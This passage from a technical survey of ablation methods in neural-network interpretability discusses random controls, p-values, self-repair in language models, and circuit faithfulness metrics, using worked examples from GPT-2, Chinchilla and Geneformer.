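They also proved that processing a ranking can improve its score while erasing all its information about the model. The proof uses their example with two random bits, where the label always equals the first. Suppose one model uses the first bit and another uses the second. A faithful explanation gives the bits scores of $(2, 1)$ for the first model and $(1, 2)$ for the second. ROAR removes the higher-scoring bit, so retrained accuracy is 50% for the first model and 100% for the second, an average of 75%.

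Now replace the first score with the sum of both scores, and the second with the sum minus a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$(2,1) \to (3,\, 3-\varepsilon), \qquad (1,2) \to (3,\, 3-\varepsilon).$$

The new scores are the same for both models, so they contain no information about which model they explain. If $Z$ is the bit the model uses and $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ are the scores before and after processing, then $I(Z; A \mid X)$ is one bit and $I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X)$ is zero. But ROAR now always removes the first bit, and retrained accuracy falls to 50% for both models, so the uninformative ranking does better on ROAR than the original.

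Rankings computed without the model are also a useful comparison. An edge filter is the standard choice for images, and in the ROAR results of Hooker and colleagues it beat several methods that use the model. If an explanation beats random pixels but not an edge filter, or a blurred version of one, its success may come entirely from the structure of the image.

### How many random draws are enough

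Studies often compare the selected components with a single random set. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, measured how misleading this can be. Das forced chosen attention heads in speech-processing language models to attend to one of six speakers, so that the model would describe what that speaker said. This steers the model rather than removing parts of it, but it needs the same kind of control.

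In the Ultravox model, one group of 29 heads steered the description to the right speaker on 38.3% of trials. Five random sets of 29 heads, all with the same number in each layer, succeeded on between 0.8% and 65.0%. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that the chosen heads were much better or much worse than random ones. In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%. Larger sets narrowed the range in Ultravox but widened it in Qwen2-Audio, and Das had no explanation, so it is hard to know in advance how many draws a test needs.

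A confidence interval calculated by resampling the test examples shows how much the result would change with other recordings. The interval doesn't account for the main uncertainty, which is which heads the researcher happened to draw.

Xu's results changed in this way. In OLMo 1B, removing five selected heads lowered accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name by 32 points. In the first random draw, removing other heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the advantage of the selected heads as essentially infinite. But over ten draws, random removal lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so the selected heads did about five times as much damage.

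With many draws, a researcher can calculate a p-value, the probability of so good a result if the selected set were no different from the controls. Let $B$ be the number of random sets and $k$ the number that do at least as much damage as the selected set. Then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set itself. If it were another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, which is 1/2 with one random set, 0.048 with 20 and 0.001 with 1,000.

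Testing several sets at once requires more random draws. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared 12 ways of finding the attention heads that a model uses to look at images. Testing more sets makes it likelier that one will pass by luck, so they used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 draws, the smallest possible corrected p-value would be 12/21, or 0.57, and no set could pass. For two of the sets they used 250 draws, which lowers that minimum to 12/251, or 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

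Both sets of heads passed the test. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped them from attending to the image, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.116 and 0.126, while the 250 random sets for each had almost no effect on average. They also tested sets meant to cause generic damage, including whole layers and random sets two or four times as large. The drop was at most 0.025 for these sets. For the 100 heads that attend most to images, it was −0.002, a slight rise, so strong attention to the image does not explain the result either.

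With steering, however, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its layer-matched controls. The same heads can therefore differ clearly from random ones under one intervention but not under another.

### A complete test on GPT-2 small

Huang's audit of attention heads in GPT-2 small combines most of these controls, and the calculations took less than four minutes on a laptop processor. The model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang proceeded as follows:

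1. Generate 200 examples and divide them into a selection half and a held-out half before measuring anything.
2. On the selection half, set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and record how far the log-probability of the correct word falls.
3. Select the five heads with the largest drops.
4. Measure the average drop for these five on the held-out half.
5. Draw five heads at random from all 144 and calculate their average drop on the held-out half. Do this 1,000 times.
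6. Draw another 1,000 sets that have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but contain none of its members.
7. Calculate a p-value for each kind of control.

The held-out half protects against luck in the selection. If no head had any effect and the measurements contained only noise, the best five of 144 would average about two standard deviations above zero. Random sets would average zero, so comparing against them would make the false discovery look convincing. The top five would lose this advantage when tested on the held-out examples.

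On held-out data, the five selected heads still had a larger average effect than either control: 0.412 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. An effect of 0.412 nats means that removing one of the five typically lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of the 2,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the selected set, so both p-values were 1/1001, or about 0.001. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

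The test took little compute because Huang calculated the control sets from the 144 single-head results, without running the model again. So the 0.412 nats is an average over five separate removals, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed together.

### Code that removes the wrong thing

Huang began by checking an existing program for removing heads and found that it didn't remove them. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a short vector $h_i$. The layer joins these vectors and multiplies them by a matrix:

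$$\text{output} = W_O\,[h_1; h_2; \dots; h_{12}].$$

To remove the third head, a researcher has to set $h_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The program instead set the third twelfth of the output to zero after the multiplication, when every number was already a mixture of all 12 heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with those of the correct version, and the two versions had none of their top five heads in common.

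A random control can't reveal this mistake, because the program mishandles the random heads in the same way. Huang instead added automatic tests, which confirm that the corrected code changes only the intended part of the input to $W_O$ and that the model returns to normal afterwards.

### Measures that cannot move

Accuracy is a poor measure when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task. If removing a head lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.95 to 0.55, the log-probability falls by 0.55 nats, but the answer is still right and accuracy doesn't change (a ceiling effect). On simple additions, the model scored 0.0%, so accuracy could not fall any further. Huang used log-probability to select and test the heads because it can still change in both cases.

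Xu observed the same kind of hidden effect in OLMoE, a third language model. Removing the heads that attend to the wrong name in a sentence left accuracy almost unchanged, but the difference between the right and wrong names' scores, before conversion to probabilities, fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

Removing random directions can also lower a model's accuracy to near its minimum. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing grammatical relations lowered its accuracy from 56.98% to 4.67%, and so did removing random directions. Both removals left BERT with almost no usable information, so the tie doesn't show that the two kinds of information are equally important.

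Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, suggest marking two limits on the removal curve. They worked with tables of data, such as records of loan applicants. The first limit is a floor, set by the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, from which it can learn nothing useful. If the real model's performance falls below this floor, they suspect that unfamiliar inputs are responsible. For the second limit, they add four columns of random numbers to the data before training. Features that rank below these columns are probably unimportant, so the part of the curve where those features are removed is weak evidence of the ranking's quality.

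### Damage to one task or to all of them

Heads that matter for copying may also matter for everything else. To test this, a researcher can remove the same heads during an off-target task, one that should not depend on them. Huang used the additions as the off-target task and subtracted the drop on it from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random ones, but random sets varied so much that the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the heads again mattered for copying, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274.

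Huang concludes that the five heads affect copying more than other heads do, but finds no reliable evidence that their role is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, heads selected the same way did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001). Addition is an awkward comparison task because neither model can do it. A task that the model performs well, but in a different way from copying, would be more informative.

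An off-target test can also use the same question with a different input. Kadir and Sonntag asked their model which of four things a photograph showed, and measured the change in probability after the removal. They then repeated the removal with a photograph that showed none of the four, and subtracted the second change from the first. Any damage to the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions should appear in both cases and cancel out.

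### What each control can establish

| Control | What success rules out | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of random components | Any removal of this size would do as much damage | No evidence that the selected components are special, or a removal too crude to show it |
| Layer-matched components | The damage comes from the depth of the selected components | Depth may explain the damage, or the layer may be so fragile that the control is useless |
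| Components matched on activation size or frequency | The selected components do damage only because they are stronger or more often active | Strength or frequency may explain the damage |
| Random regions of the same shape | Connected holes produce the good score | The shape of the mask may explain the score |
| Edge filter or blurred heatmap | Structure in the image is enough for the score | The ranking may contain no information about the model |
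| Many random draws | One weak random set made the selected components look good | Some random sets do as much damage as the selected one |
| Held-out examples | Luck in the selection produced the effect | The ranking partly reflects noise |
| Restoring the removed information | The removal destroyed other information that the model needs | The drop overstates the importance of the intended information |
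| Off-target task | The removal harms the model in general | The components may matter for many tasks |
| Continuous measure, with a known floor | Accuracy hides the effect because it can't move | The comparison is uninformative until the researcher changes the measure or the task |
| Test of the removal code | The program alters something other than the selected component | Every result is invalid, including the random control |

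## When removing an important part changes little: redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a model computes $8\max(a,b)+c$ and all three inputs equal 1, so its output is 9. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output at 9, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the output to 8. A researcher who removes one input at a time will rank $c$ first and find no effect for $a$ or $b$, even though removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output to 1.

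Shapley values, which average each component's effect over all removal orders, rank these components better. Removing $a$ causes a drop of 8 in the half of the orders where $b$ is already gone and no drop in the other half, so its value is 4. By symmetry, $b$ also gets 4. Removing $c$ causes a drop of 1 in every order, so its value is 1.

A removal test may prefer the wrong ranking if it removes too few components:

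| Components removed | Ranking with $c$ first | Random order, on average | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top two | 1 | 3.33 | 8 |
| AOPC over the whole curve | 2.75 | 3.17 | 4.25 |

After one removal, the Shapley ranking looks worse than random, but after two it is far better, and the ranking with $c$ first has fallen below random.

Two components of a model are redundant when either can do the same job without the other. Kadem and Zheng point out that redundancy makes removal measures ambiguous, because the importance of one component depends on whether the other is present. They also recount that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time, and most removals made little difference. Researchers therefore often get null results and need to know how to interpret them.

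Looking more closely at the intact model may not reveal a backup. If we change $b$ to 0.9 in the example and add a component $d$, also 0.9, that the formula ignores, both $b$ and $d$ have an activation of 0.9, a gradient of zero and no effect when removed. But once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the output by 7.2, while removing $d$ still changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no score based on these three measurements of the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A null result from a single removal therefore shows only that the model can do without the component while everything else is in place.

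### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the example, $b$ has the same value whether or not $a$ is present. In a language model, other components may also change their outputs when one is missing and partly make up for it, which is called self-repair. This involves no learning, because the later layers receive different inputs and their fixed weights turn these into different outputs within the same run.

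Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across it in GPT-2 small. They were studying the task on which Li and Janson later compared replacement values, where the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Three attention heads, which they named name movers, copy the right name to the output. The researchers replaced all three with their average outputs. To their surprise, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. (They measured this preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

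After the removal, Wang and colleagues searched for heads that directly affected the output, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name.

When Gong and colleagues removed the same three name movers, the logit difference fell about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

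McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a larger model by comparing two quantities. The direct effect of a removal is the drop in output that would occur if every other component kept its original output. The total effect is the drop that actually occurs when the other components are free to respond. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}.$$

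If a removal has a direct effect of 10 and a total effect of 3, the rest of the network has restored 7, or 70% of the loss.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's most likely answer. Removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so they expected the logit to fall at least as much as it would from losing the layer's direct contribution alone. For most prompts and layers, it fell less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the network restored about 70% of the loss. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect after the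 monster that grows new heads.

Self-repair also occurs when researchers remove single heads during ordinary text prediction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran the language model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to measure repair of the head's actual role rather than noise. The network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable change.

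When repair is incomplete, removing an important component usually still has a measurable effect, so a removal test can detect it. But the test can still rank components wrongly. If a component has a direct effect of 10 and the network repairs 90% of the loss, the measured effect is only 1, so the component looks less important than one with a direct effect of 2 and no repair.

### Where the compensation comes from

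Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would encourage robustness in the same way.

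Some of the compensation comes from normalisation, a step that divides a layer's activation vector by its overall size. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, 6 for the right answer and 8 for everything else. Its length is 10, so the right answer scores 6/10, or 0.6. If a head that supplied 3 of the 6 is removed, the length falls to about 8.54 and the right answer scores 3/8.54, or about 0.35. With the old divisor, it would have scored 0.3. The smaller divisor therefore restores about a sixth of the loss, even though the other components' outputs haven't changed.

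Compensation also comes from components that suppress the model's answer. McGrath and colleagues found blocks of neurons in late layers that lower the logit of the most likely token. When the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted this token, these neurons lowered its logit less. Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of such neurons, and thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of it.

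Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that most compensation comes from an opposition that already exists in the intact model, and that removal merely releases it. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much another component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

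$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The contribution of a backup component would stay flat until the core signal had weakened enough to switch it on, and then rise. A component with a fixed response would produce a straight line. Of 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

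Of the 68 slopes, 52 were negative, meaning the component contributed more as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the right verdict in the intact model, and up to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. In Wang and colleagues' name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

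The results of Gong and colleagues fit this account better than their term "dormant backup" suggests, because the backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and contributed more with each name mover removed. Both teams found that normalisation played a limited role. It explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues audited. When Gong and colleagues kept the original divisors, the effects of the backup heads still grew about 80% as much as when the divisors could change. These figures come from two narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on general text. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

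The measured amount of self-repair depends on the replacement value. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing both with 3 removes the distinction. Replacing both with 0 also inserts unusually strong evidence for "false", because 0 is three times as far from 3 as the normal "false" activation of 2. This is an example of spoofing, and the counterweights respond to the inserted evidence as well as to the lost distinction.

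### Removing heads from a model of gene activity

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a striking null result. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. Some researchers use its attention weights to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov tested whether the heads that seem to encode this information matter for a related prediction:

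1. Rank all 324 heads by how well their attention weights recover known pairs of regulators and targets from a database.
2. Remove a set of heads by setting their outputs to zero.
3. Use attention weights to predict which genes respond when an experiment turns down one particular gene, and repeat this for 280 genes.
4. Score the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

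The intact model scored 0.704. Removing the top-ranked heads hardly changed the score, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov also removed blocks of neurons from whole layers.

| Removed | Change in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 heads | +0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 heads | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 heads | −0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 heads | −0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Bottom 5 heads | +0.0025 | 0.005 |
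| 10 random heads | −0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 | below $10^{-8}$ |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 | 0.35 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Neurons in layer 15 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Neurons in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Neurons in layer 8 | −0.0053 | below $10^{-4}$ |

Kendiukhov concludes that the information is redundant and spread across the whole network. A post on the same work, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, goes further and says the heads most aligned with known regulation are the most dispensable.

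Alternatively, the ranking may track something the prediction does not depend on. Simple properties of single genes predicted the responses much better than attention did. Cell-to-cell variation in a gene's activity alone gave an AUROC of 0.881. Adding attention weights to a predictor based on such properties changed its AUROC by −0.0004. A head could therefore encode real regulatory relationships and still contribute nothing measurable to this score.

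The random control is also weak. Removing 50 random heads did far less damage than removing 20, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which heads are drawn. The drop from removing the top 50 heads is close to the drop from removing 10 random heads, yet only the second counts as an effect. Kendiukhov matched one control on how widely the heads spread their attention, and removing it lowered AUROC by 0.0042, but the paper describes no control matched by layer. The top-ranked heads probably tend to come from later layers than the control heads, because attention in later layers recovers known regulation better. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* compared heads within the same layers of three other models and found instead that heads strongly associated with biological features mattered more than uninformative ones. The models and tasks were mostly different,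 so this doesn't refute Kendiukhov's result.

The order of the layers raises a more basic problem. As McGrath and colleagues note, removing a component can only affect what comes after it. The predictions come from attention weights in one layer, but the paper doesn't state which layer the removal experiments used. It names layer 13 as the primary layer, and with nothing removed, layer 13 scores 0.704, the same as the baseline. If Kendiukhov read the score from layer 13, removing anything after that layer's attention step could not change it.

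This would explain the pattern in the last four rows of the table. The heads in layer 14 come too late to affect layer 13. So do the neurons in layers 13 to 15, because the neurons in each layer come after its attention heads. The neurons in layer 8 come early enough, and removing them did change the score. This explanation would also account for the missing p-values, since the statistical test Kendiukhov used has nothing to rank if all 280 differences are exactly zero. Redundancy would be unlikely to produce exact zeros, because a network that compensates for a missing part almost always leaves some small difference.

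The same explanation could account for the damage done by removing random heads. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 17, 13 of the 18 come before layer 13, so about 14 of 20 random heads could affect the score. A set of mostly late heads would contain fewer heads that could affect it. But this can't be the whole explanation for the top-ranked heads, because removing the top five changed the score slightly, so at least one of them must have been able to affect it.

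Kendiukhov did check that related interventions changed the model. Replacing the attention of top-ranked heads with uniform attention altered the final outputs about 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. But one would expect late heads to affect the final outputs more, and they can do so without changing anything in layer 13. Kendiukhov also reports the largest change in the model's internal activations, but that change may also have occurred after layer 13.

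The paper's results fit a readout from layer 13 but do not prove it, and its layer numbering is inconsistent, with one table running from 0 to 17 and other results referring to a layer 18. Comparing the attention weights used to compute the score before and after each removal would settle the question. If the weights are identical, we cannot infer from the null result whether the model has redundancy or whether it uses the removed heads.

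### Tests that separate the explanations

A researcher with a null result should begin with that comparison, because it takes almost no effort and can make further tests unnecessary. The next step is a positive control, which means removing something that is certain to matter if the test works. Kendiukhov acknowledges having no decisive positive control for regulatory relationships, so the negative results could reflect a limitation of the test.

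Comparing the sum of the single-removal effects with the effect of removing everything can reveal interactions that single removals miss. In the opening example, the single effects add up to 1, while removing everything has an effect of 9, so interactions account for the other 8. Kendiukhov made this comparison for scGPT, another model of gene activity, in 16 sets of results that covered three tissues. In 10 of them, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain, and the median of its estimated lower bound was 72.5% of the total effect. Rankings based on single removals are unreliable when the gap is that large.

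Removing components together shows where the interactions are. For two components, the interaction is

$$\text{drop}(a,b) - \text{drop}(a) - \text{drop}(b),$$

which is 8 in the example. Geneformer has 52,326 pairs of heads, and testing only pairs would miss a job that three heads share. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a set of heads already known to matter:

1. Remove each other head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
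2. Remove the known set.
3. Remove each other head as well and measure the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the known set, this ranking identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most like the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Starting from these sets instead lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so general damage to the model is not enough to identify the backups. The method worked less well in 12 further tests. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

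Keep-only tests instead remove everything except the component being tested. With only $a$ present, the example model outputs 8 of its original 9, whereas an irrelevant component would give 0. This is strong evidence that $a$ can do the job, but it doesn't show that $b$ can too. In a real network, keeping a few heads and removing hundreds produces activations unlike any in training, so a low score may only mean that the rest of the network has stopped working.

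Shapley values combine all these cases into an average, but they can hide the type of interaction:

| Model | Drop without $a$ | Drop without $b$ | Drop without both | Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8\max(a,b)+c$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| $4a+4b+c$ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| $8\min(a,b)+c$ | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 and 4 |

In the first model, either component is enough. In the second, they contribute independently, and in the third, the model needs both. The Shapley values are the same in all three, so a researcher should report the single and joint drops as well. Computing exact values also requires testing every combination of components, and 20 components have over a million, so larger models need random sampling. On artificial data with known interactions, Kendiukhov found a correlation of 0.789 between the Shapley ranking and the correct ranking, compared with 0.412 for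 the ranking from single removals. But Kendiukhov built the assumptions of the theory into those data, so they don't show how large the advantage would be in a real model.

None of these tests distinguishes self-repair from ordinary redundancy. To tell them apart, a researcher can remove a component while freezing later ones at their original outputs. In $8\max(a,b)+c$, freezing $b$ makes no difference, because removing $a$ doesn't change $b$. But suppose a model outputs $a + r$, where a later component computes $r = 1 - a$. When $a = 1$, $r$ is 0 and the output is 1. Setting $a$ to 0 raises $r$ to 1, so the output stays at 1. If $r$ is frozen at 0 instead, the output falls to 0.

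Gong and colleagues used this test on the backup heads. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own ranking placed highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. This shows that the response of the selected heads produced much of the repair. However, freezing also mixes outputs from a damaged run with outputs from an intact one, a combination that may never occur naturally.

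A small drop in performance after important parts are removed is not enough to show redundancy. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored the attention heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model). When they removed the six heads that scored highest for contributing to correct detections, the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.014, to 0.898. They suggest that the network has redundant heads, but leave testing this to future work. The drop would also be small if their scoring method had overstated the importance of those six heads. A direct test would be to remove the six heads and check whether the effects of other heads grow.

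## Testing whole circuits by removing everything else

A ranking of single components is not enough to explain how a model carries out a task from start to finish, so many researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that does the task. The rest of the model is the circuit's complement.

To test whether a circuit produces a behaviour on its own, researchers ablate the rest of the model and check whether the behaviour survives. They then ablate the circuit instead and check whether the behaviour disappears.

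The best-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task, which is the name-completion task from the earlier sections. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads and works in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
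2. Other heads use this to turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.
3. The name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

The 26 heads also include the backup name movers and a few heads that push against the right name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For a circuit, faithfulness has a narrower meaning than for explanations in general: how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's when the complement is ablated. Let $F(C)$ be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ is left, and $F(M)$ the same average for the intact model $M$. The share of the logit difference recovered is

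$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%.$$

A score of 100% means that, on average, the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the model does. A negative score means that it favors the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. With only the circuit left, it was 0.46 lower, which gives a score of 87%. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They left all the blocks of neurons in place, although the model can't do the task if every block after the first is removed. The 87% therefore measures the circuit's heads combined with nearly all the model's neurons.

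A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Take the earlier example of a model that computes $8\max(a,b)+c$, with all inputs equal to 1. The circuit $\{a,c\}$ is perfectly faithful because it gives the full output of 9, but it omits $b$, which can replace $a$. Removing $a$ from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit's output falls to 1 while the model's stays at 9.

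Completeness generalises this check. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage. The circuit $\{a,c\}$ fails with a gap of 8.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing unnecessary. Removing $b$ from $\{a,b,c\}$ changes nothing while $a$ is present, but $b$ still belongs there. The definition allows for this by asking only that each component $v$ matter after the removal of some other set $K$:

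$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for at least one } K.$$

With $K=\{a\}$, removing $b$ lowers the output from 9 to 1, so $b$ passes.

Testing completeness exactly means trying every subset of heads, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. When they searched for the worst case by adding one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their strictest test. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

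They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the more detailed circuit's differed by 0.46. Tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the circuit that omits more of the mechanism.

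### Six choices behind one score

The 87% also depends on how the researchers carried out the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection, or a complete path from input to output |
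| Replacement value | Zero, mean, activation from another input, noise |
| Positions in the text | All tokens, or only certain ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered input |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two ran this test in the same way. For example, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with averages and treated each position in the text separately. The tests of ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, replaced the activations carried by single connections with activations from an altered input, at every position.

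One way to test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behavior is to run the model on the normal sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit. Another is to run the model on an altered sentence and restore the circuit's activations from the normal sentence. The second test may overstate what the circuit can do alone, because the restored components can also send the right information through connections outside the circuit.

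Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised its score substantially. Using activations from single sentences instead of averages lowered it, though for connections this difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position, rather than only at the positions specified in the circuit's description, also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to what the original researchers had described, which treated connections and positions separately, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

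Details that researchers might not think to report also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the wrong name came first in the sentence than when the right name did. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for newly discovered circuits that contain 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with the right name first scored worse on such sentences (−0.12) than on those with the wrong name first (0.20).

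The order of averaging and computing the percentage also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then computed the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Sentences on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the second calculation, and Miller and colleagues found a few with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

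Those outliers come from dividing by a number near zero, but scores on more typical sentences varied too. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by being too strong on some sentences and too weak on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

The choice of replacement activations can change a test's baseline score, as it did for a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The model, Pythia-2.8B, had to choose between three sports. When Miller and colleagues replaced all its activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% when they replaced everything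 outside it this way. This doesn't refute the claim of the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not everything needed to give the answer.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass. When averages over similar sentences replace the activations, the model already has the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Two researchers using different ablations could therefore find different circuits and both be right about the task they had set. However, if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections.

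### Formal tests

A score of 87% does not show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Their three strict tests are:

1. **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
2. **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, how well the rest of the model does on an example should have no statistical relation to how well the full model did.
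3. **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that is known to be useless.

The third test needs useless connections for comparison. The researchers made them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. They assumed that the added path did nothing for the task.

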